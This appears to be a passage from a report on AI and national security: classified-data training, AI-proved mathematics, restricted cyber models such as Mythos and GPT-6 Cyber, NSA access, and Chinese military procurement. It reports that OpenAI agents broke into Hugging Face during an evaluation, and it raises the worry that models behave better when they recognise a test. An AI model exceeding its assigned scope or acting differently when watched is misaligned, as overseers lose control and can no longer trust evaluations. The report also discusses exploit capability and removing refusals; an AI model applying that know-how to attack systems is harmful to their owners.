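Training on the archive changes the model's weights through next-word prediction, as in base training. At each step, every weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. Once the model has trained on many reports, the scientist can ask about the alloy without anyone supplying a document. The model may also have learned a pattern spread over thousands of reports that no search would have gathered into one prompt.

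The information the model learns this way carries no labels. Engineers cannot identify and lock the weights that hold one report, and they cannot reliably delete that report later. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages of their training text word for word. A laboratory therefore has to protect the weights as strictly as the most sensitive document in the archive. American law also treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, so a new answer from the model could be secret even if no document in the archive contains it.

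| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secrets are | In the archive, its search index and the prompts | In the weights as well |
| Access by clearance | Software can withhold a passage | Every user draws on the same weights |
| Moving to a newer model | Connect it to the same archive | Repeat the training |
| What a thief gains from the weights alone | A commercial model | A commercial model and an unknown part of the archive |

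An agency that trains a model on intercepted communications faces the same problem. For most laboratory work, retrieval seems better than training, because commercial models improve so quickly that a secretly trained model soon falls behind. Training is worthwhile only when the useful knowledge lies in patterns across the whole archive.

### What weapons-test records add

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Instruments recorded the timing, radiation and energy of each explosion, and physicists use these records to check the computer codes that predict how an old or altered weapon would behave.

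The general physics is in textbooks, but the records of how a particular device behaved in a test are not. A model trained on public text could produce plausible numbers for such a test, but nobody without the records could tell whether they were right. A state cannot buy the records legally, so it would have to steal them or carry out its own tests, which foreign seismic stations would probably detect.

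Other nuclear powers have records of their own designs. The Soviet Union carried out 715 tests and China 45. The American advantage in data predates language models by decades. The models could make the archive easier to use, but they cannot add data from new tests.

Training on these records does not necessarily make a model better at other tasks. The records contain very little data compared with the trillions of words used in base training, and much of it is measurements in specialised formats. Heavy training on one narrow archive can even weaken other skills, so a weapons laboratory could end up with an assistant that is excellent at stockpile work but worse at programming than the public version of the same model.

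### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Research in pure mathematics does not require a secret archive, because the field's definitions, theorems and open problems are public. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and a group can include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI has not named the model. It said that it was working towards a release but gave no date.

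OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

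The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each published result. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost every result came from one agent working from one prompt.

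These low costs suggest that the ability was in the model. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that OpenAI denies this. If the allegation about spending is right, it is hard to tell how much of that result came from the model and how much from the money. Three hours of computing leaves much less room for doubt, though the figure comes from OpenAI.

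The company withheld most of what another company would need to repeat the work, including the model's weights. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

### What proof software and mathematicians have confirmed

Many of the manuscripts came with a second version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive but wrong argument fails the check. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. A month later, Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* put it at about a third. The two may have counted different units.

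OpenAI found a sign error within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts, one with the error and two that depended on it, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

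Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the one mathematicians meant. As of 10 October, nobody had done this for the release as a whole. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

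The most thoroughly checked result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function has infinitely many zeros with real parts between 0 and 1, and their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of these zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

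Mathematicians have a formula for the approximate number of primes below *x*. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the formula's error is at most roughly *x*^*θ*. There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below *x* = 10^80. The new result limits the error there to roughly 10^70, and the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^40. Before October, nobody had proved such a bound for any fixed *θ* below 1.

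The Lean statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to misstate the theorem. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Number theorists have also studied the 199-page argument. It relies partly on techniques developed by Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

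According to Quanta Magazine, human experts had not worked through other recent AI proofs in the same way by 19 October. One mathematician told a colleague that a manuscript on a favourite problem of his was so unintelligible that he would have thrown it straight in the bin as a journal editor. Some results also depend on others. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two more unconfirmed results from the same release. An error in either could invalidate it, as the sign error invalidated two of the withdrawn papers.

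OpenAI released even less with its next famous result. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that it was satisfied, and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page version in ordinary language remained private. The committee had checked that the code addressed the right problem, but its members did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

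### Whether another laboratory has matched the results

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page explanation, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library then verified the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December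 others had cut the code to 300,000 lines and leading mathematicians were starting to understand it.

If every zero has real part 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. Anthropic's result, which came 45 days later, therefore implies what OpenAI proved about the zeta function. But OpenAI's manuscript also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which the Riemann hypothesis proper does not.

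Those 45 days are a poor measure of the lag between the two companies' models, because both dates are publication dates and either company could have had the ability earlier. Anthropic could read OpenAI's proof from 6 October, but it had also been working on the problem before then. In August an unreleased Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The company did not expect the techniques used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge may also have used a version of Claude that is unavailable to customers.

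Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) counted Google, too, among the companies reporting advances in September. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a blog post by therandomarchivist and a weak source, lists six papers from a Google research agent on 25 November. The papers suggest that Google has comparable skill in research mathematics, but they concern other problems and don't show that it can reproduce any of the 372 results.

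Public models may not be far behind unreleased ones. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from OpenAI's Astra model on 1 August, and *GPT-6 Astra* says the model's release began on 3 September, about a month later. The lag for the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts is unknown. On 17 November OpenAI released a newer public model, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as its frontier model for the hardest projects, but this may not be the model that wrote the manuscripts. therandomarchivist tells of a sixteen-year-old who had used it to compile 168 entries on open conjectures by 26 November, 87 of them with Lean proofs of their stated results. If this account is accurate, a public model was producing new mathematics in bulk within two months, though the conjectures may have been much easier than those OpenAI chose to publish.

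### What a published result gives a competitor

An announcement without a proof gives a competitor very little evidence of what a model can do. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, because a competitor can check it without trusting the company or having access to the model. Readers still depend on the developer's account to know how much people helped and how many attempts failed.

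Checking proofs is also getting faster. In September a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and by November the company said it could do this in 30 hours. A competitor with similar tools would not have to wait years for human referees.

A competitor first learns that the attempt is worth making. Frank Calegari, a number theorist quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of the 7/8 result without the full hypothesis. A research director who agreed in September would have had little reason to fund an attempt. After 6 October, the same director would have known that the statement was true and that an existing model could prove it. OpenAI's cost figures would also have helped, since they suggest that most of the other results need a better model more than a bigger budget.

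OpenAI also released the proofs under an open-source licence, so a competitor can build on their methods or use them to train its own model. It can also set its model the same problems and let Lean score the answers. A competitor would learn more from the model's full working, but OpenAI released only summaries of it, for ten results. It is disputed how much anyone can learn from the mathematics. Dunn saw a new combination of familiar ideas in the zeta proof, but Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically", as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports.

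A rival state would want to know what else such a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argues in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the Riemann proof should also work on anything that can be definitely tested, including the improvement of AI itself. Defector points out that physics relies on experiment to choose between theories that are all mathematically possible, so the methods may not carry over as well there. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure proves little, but weapons research also relies on experiment. A model that is superb at proofs could improve the mathematics in a weapons code, but the laboratory would still need its test records to find out whether the code was right.

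Companies also have reasons to publish that a weapons laboratory lacks. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when it released the manuscripts, and impressive results could help its valuation. A state that wanted to hide a similar ability could publish nothing, which would leave its rivals with no proofs to check.

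## Mythos, Astra and other cyber models with restricted access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software, only to selected organisations. It had to keep most of the flaws secret until someone had fixed them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Mythos and published the results, so outsiders have measurements of Mythos that they lack for Claude Gov.

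### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as read another user's files. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

Anthropic said it found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser during a few weeks of using Mythos Preview. Its security researchers said the model could also exploit such flaws when a user told it to. Criminals or foreign intelligence services could use the same ability to break into many computers, so Anthropic did not offer the model to the public.

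Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that could find and fix flaws in important software. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders "a head start". The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations, and the programme came to cover more than 15 countries.

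Outsiders could check very little of the original claim. More than 99 per cent of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic could describe only the fixed ones, probably a few dozen. The claim of flaws in every major operating system and browser is weaker than it sounds, because one flaw in each would make it true. The announcement also did not show how many of these flaws an older model would have found with the same time and money.

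Unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor, according to OECD's incident database entry *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), although the entry's summary is AI-generated and gives little detail. Each new partner adds another possible route for unauthorised access. However, someone who uses a model through another person's account does not get the weights, and the developer can close the account.

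### The 32-step cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. The UK institute's range imitates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Before Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average.

| Model | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
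| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | UK institute, April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | UK institute, April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | UK institute, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | UK institute, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished 7 of 10 attempts | OpenAI |

OpenAI reports only 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The difference hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish three or fewer attempts in about 27 per cent of such tests, and six or more in about 26 per cent. The two Mythos results could therefore differ by luck alone. The evidence is much stronger for the improvement from a model that typically got stuck halfway to models that sometimes finished.

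Small gains in reliability have a large effect on a long attack. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability *p* and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing a 32-step attack is then *p*^32, which is 30 per cent when *p* is 96.3 per cent and 60 per cent when *p* is 98.4 per cent. In practice some steps are harder than others and a model can try again, but the calculation shows how a slightly more reliable model can complete twice as many attacks.

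The range has no active defenders to watch the network, shut the intruder out or change passwords, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A good score therefore suggests that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network on its own. It is much weaker evidence that the model could take over a military network with staff on duty. The range also does not test whether a model can stay unnoticed for months, as intelligence services want.

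Even so, the results give an unusually clear measure of lag between the two American companies: Anthropic's lead in skill lasted weeks. Mythos Preview first finished the range in April, and by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its score. GPT-5.5 was already available to OpenAI's ordinary customers, with safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that OpenAI's specialised cyber model also beat Anthropic's newer Mythos on one test, soon after that Mythos model's release.

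### The same skills with different permissions

A developer can sell the same capabilities with different restrictions without training a new base model. For an approved customer, it can switch off the filters around the model, supply a version trained to refuse less, or do both.

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure. It offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

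OpenAI has published figures that separate permission from skill more precisely. Its programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, without the outer filters. Daybreak Red gives them a specialised model, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further on security tasks and taught to refuse less. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company compares how often each version responds to a set of advanced security requests:

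| Version | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to how often the model refused these requests, because nearly all the refusals came from its own training. OpenAI had to retrain the model to remove them. The test measures whether the model responds, not whether its answer works, and OpenAI chose requests that it expected a cautious model to refuse.

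The two versions were close in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on the ExploitGym test and at judging how serious a new flaw was. But Sol did best on a harder exploit test in its standard form. Sol was also better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model's shorter reports. Approved defenders were allowed to do more with the restricted model, though it was slightly less skilled at some tasks.

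### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In early August, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6 Astra, its next general model, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but withheld the advanced cyber functions from ordinary users.

OpenAI rates its models by the harm they could do, and "Critical" is the level above "High", the rating it had given GPT-5.6-Cyber. A cyber model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, according to *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* in the Russian outlet The Insider.

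On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and also rated Critical. OpenAI released it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. On ExploitGym it scored 48.5 per cent, against 42.4 per cent for Astra and 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's restricted cyber models thus gained about 16 points in three months, but Astra, the general model, already scored about 10 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

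The difference in permission was far larger. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes another test on which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra, even with Daybreak Blue, refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably had about twenty. Because Astra refused every task, its score does not measure its ability to do them. A rival with a model as capable as Astra that did not refuse such tasks would already have most of what GPT-6 Cyber offers, while a rival with an ordinary Astra account would first have to get past the safeguards.

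Results on real software are easier to check than OpenAI's own tests, because other people maintain the software. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high-severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer saying that several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the browser. GPT-6 Cyber also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same setup.

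The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is roughly $1,300 per exploit, which any government that had the model could afford.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, the company also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within its assignment. In a simulation based on that incident, the model left an off-limits service alone in 99.93 per cent of tests when given no special instructions, compared with 94.49 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI worries that a model may recognise such a test and behave better in it, so both figures may be too high.

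Anthropic has since introduced Mythos 5.1, which it describes as better at cybersecurity and biology. At that point it still limited access to a small set of organisations it had vetted. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, covers a later version.

### Who has Daybreak, and what NATO does with it

Daybreak reaches many more users than Glasswing did at first. In September 2026 about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces had access, some of them in defence and law enforcement, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI checks their identity, makes them sign undertakings about their use and monitors that use. From September individual users also had to log in with a hardware security key.

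Many more organisations benefit indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that firms such as Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike use the models on behalf of their customers without giving them direct access. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with American water utilities, power companies, local governments and small banks. The company hopes they will use the full amount within six months. Organisations like these often have old systems and few security staff, so access to a model alone might do little for them.

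NATO joined the acknowledged users on 17 November. OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it works with the agency that runs the alliance's networks, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. An agent often resends the same code to the model at every step, and a raw count includes each repetition. The figure shows heavy use, but not how much software NATO has checked or what it found. The agency's head, Dylan Browne, said the models would strengthen cyber resilience and "enhance our operational advantage", according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*.

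OpenAI gives more detail about its other European users:

- The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes.
- ENISA and the EU institutions' own security team reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them.
- Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. It confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

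The Polish case is the best evidence of direct protection because the fixes stopped real attackers. People directed the research and tested each finding on real systems, so the result cannot be attributed to the model alone.

OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a NATO-linked exercise in which participants built and ran AI agents for "cyber operations", a term that covers both attack and defence. People who learn to run such agents there can use the skill elsewhere, though the exercise itself was not an operation against a foreign state.

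### The National Security Agency and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American military networks. It is part of the Pentagon, which was trying to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk when Mythos appeared. By 16 April the White House and Anthropic were discussing federal use of the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to its account in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

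Later reporting makes the NSA's use of Mythos hard to doubt, although the agency has not named the models it uses. In June, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that some NSA analysts were losing access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn in response to government export restrictions. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* adds that the agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements. An American official said the NSA's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had received access to Mythos through Glasswing and then lost it. The government later lifted the restrictions.

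Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". The Economist quoted this, and many people online concluded that no secret network was safe. The magazine's defence editor then posted that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Red teams often start with information or access that a foreign intruder would have to obtain first. Without knowing what the NSA's testers started with, nobody can tell from Warner's remark what Mythos could do from outside.

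Civilian agencies waited longer for access. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that agencies' technology chiefs did not know how to get the model or use it on their networks. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks and infrastructure, received full access about a week before 17 June. The National Security Agency, the country's main signals intelligence agency, was therefore using the model roughly two months before CISA had full access.

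### Executive Order 14409 and early testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. It created a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the test to decide, after consulting CISA and other offices, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order forbids a compulsory licence for new models.

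Developers can decline to share a model, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026), which quotes him, notes that the NSA need not tell a developer the result.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he also did not say whether any developer had yet provided an unreleased system. "Access" could mean an account on a company's service, a copy of the model on a government network or a limited security test, and these would give the agency very different powers.

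A separate national security directive, also issued in June, required intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay and encouraged them to avoid depending on one supplier. The order and the directive serve different purposes, but the NSA has a part in both. If it tests a model and finds it very good at hacking, it knows before almost anyone else that its own operators should ask for that model.

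The government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In June a senator asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). If such an order took effect, the public would lose one of the few independent sources of information on closed models while the NSA learned more about them.

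Open-weight models are outside the voluntary programme. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers so on the same day its cyber director promoted American open models. Early government access would add little secrecy or control to a model that anyone can soon download. But by excluding these models, the government gives up an early look at systems that nobody can withdraw after release.

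### What is known about offensive use

The best evidence is for defensive use. People have used these models to find flaws in Firefox, MikroTik's routers and several EU systems. The makers or maintainers confirmed the flaws, which have been fixed. NATO and OpenAI say the alliance uses the models to protect its networks, but neither has published results.

Unnamed current and former officials told The New York Times, in reporting relayed by Defense One, that the NSA uses Mythos experimentally. They said the agency uses it to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model can identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The second use goes beyond defence, since the NSA is not responsible for securing those networks. But the agency could find weaknesses without exploiting them, and an evaluation may take place on a copy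 or simulation of the foreign system.

Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA has broken into a foreign network with Mythos, and Small Wars Journal calls the model's use in offensive missions unconfirmed. The NSA's job includes such operations, so it is reasonable to suspect that it would try a model that is good at them. It would also hide a success, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think it hasn't had one.

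### Do defenders or spies gain more?

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that attackers will get comparable models soon, so defenders should have them first. Early access protects a given computer if the fix for a flaw is installed on it before attackers can find that flaw. But an intelligence agency that has the model from the start can use the flaw until the fix is installed, however long other attackers would take to find it.

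Both periods are hard to estimate. A second American company matched the first Mythos score on the range within about a month, but attackers also need a model that will not refuse them. Repairs have lagged behind discoveries. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it had fixes for less than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. In November OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings from the Linux work with proposed fixes, and other fixes were still in progress, but The Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as saying that all the flaws in the announcement had been patched. Patches must also be installed before they protect anyone, which can take a long time in a power station or waterworks.

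Governments everywhere use common browsers, routers and operating systems, which weakens the claim that one state's spies gain most. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, Chinese and Russian officials who update their browsers are safer too, and the NSA may lose a way into their computers. Broad defensive use of Mythos can therefore reduce the number of flaws available to all intelligence services, including American ones.

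That protection does not cover software that a foreign ministry may run but no Glasswing or Daybreak partner will inspect, such as a program written only for the ministry or for its domestic market. The ministry cannot get the restricted model to inspect this software either, but an agency that has both the model and a copy of the software could search it for flaws. The agency also decides what to do with flaws it finds in common products. The United States has a formal process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to report a flaw or keep it for intelligence use, but outsiders rarely learn what they decide.

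Restricted access also hinders defenders. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figures support this complaint, as Blue completed only 2 per cent of the advanced requests in the August test. Daybreak Red solves the problem for approved specialists, but an independent researcher whom OpenAI turns down has to use something else.

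The order in which organisations received Mythos is a better guide than the companies' stated aims. Large American technology firms, which protect software that billions of people use, were first. The NSA had the model by April, according to Axios, while CISA got full access in June. Executive Order 14409 could give the NSA access up to 30 days before even the trusted partners. Anthropic says it found thousands of zero-days with Mythos Preview in only a few weeks, so an extra month could greatly help an agency free to search for its own purposes. The order provides for testing, but what else the agency may do with a model during that month is not public.

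How long any such advantage lasts depends on whether software runs out of serious flaws. The 81 serious flaws found in Firefox after several generations of models had searched it suggest that software has not run out yet. Each stronger restricted model can give its first users new zero-days, even in software that the previous model's users had carefully repaired.

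## Military and intelligence models in China, Israel and France

Other states cannot count on access to Claude Gov or Mythos, and some would not want to depend on an American supplier anyway. China's army mostly asks for models that Chinese companies have already published. Israeli military intelligence set out to train a model on its own intercepts, and the French defence ministry signed an agreement with the Paris company Mistral AI.

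### What the Chinese army has asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise many of their purchases on a public website. Researchers read these notices closely because the PLA reveals little else about its language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draw on thousands of AI-related documents from the past three years.

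In some of the notices, units seek models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became famous in January 2025 for strong open-weight models trained at low cost. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range where DeepSeek and other models would help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

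The requests continued in 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement records that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November. In January the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A notice in May required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, another Chinese company, to work on an internal network without internet access, where the army planned to use them to write software and build agents. The oldest request in these records, from October 2024, was for GLM, the model family of the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network.

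A procurement notice is good evidence that a unit wanted a system, but the unit may never have bought it, or soldiers may have found it useless. A contract award is stronger evidence because a company has agreed to build the system, but the project can still fail. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Counting notices can also mislead. IANS mentions a notice of 10 July for a cyber range that uses the same two phrases as the Anhui one, so both may belong to a single project. Estimates of the total also differ. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) found dozens that called for DeepSeek over six months. The website carries about 25,000 notices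 a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even dozens would be roughly one in a hundred thousand. But the army is unlikely to advertise its most secret purchases there, so the notices probably understate its interest in intelligence work.

### ChatBIT and other prototypes

The best-known Chinese military model described in a research paper is ChatBIT, which was built on Meta's Llama for open-source intelligence. Six researchers, some of them from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described it in June 2024. They took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta had released to researchers in February 2023, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They claimed that ChatBIT was roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. They did not explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT was in service.

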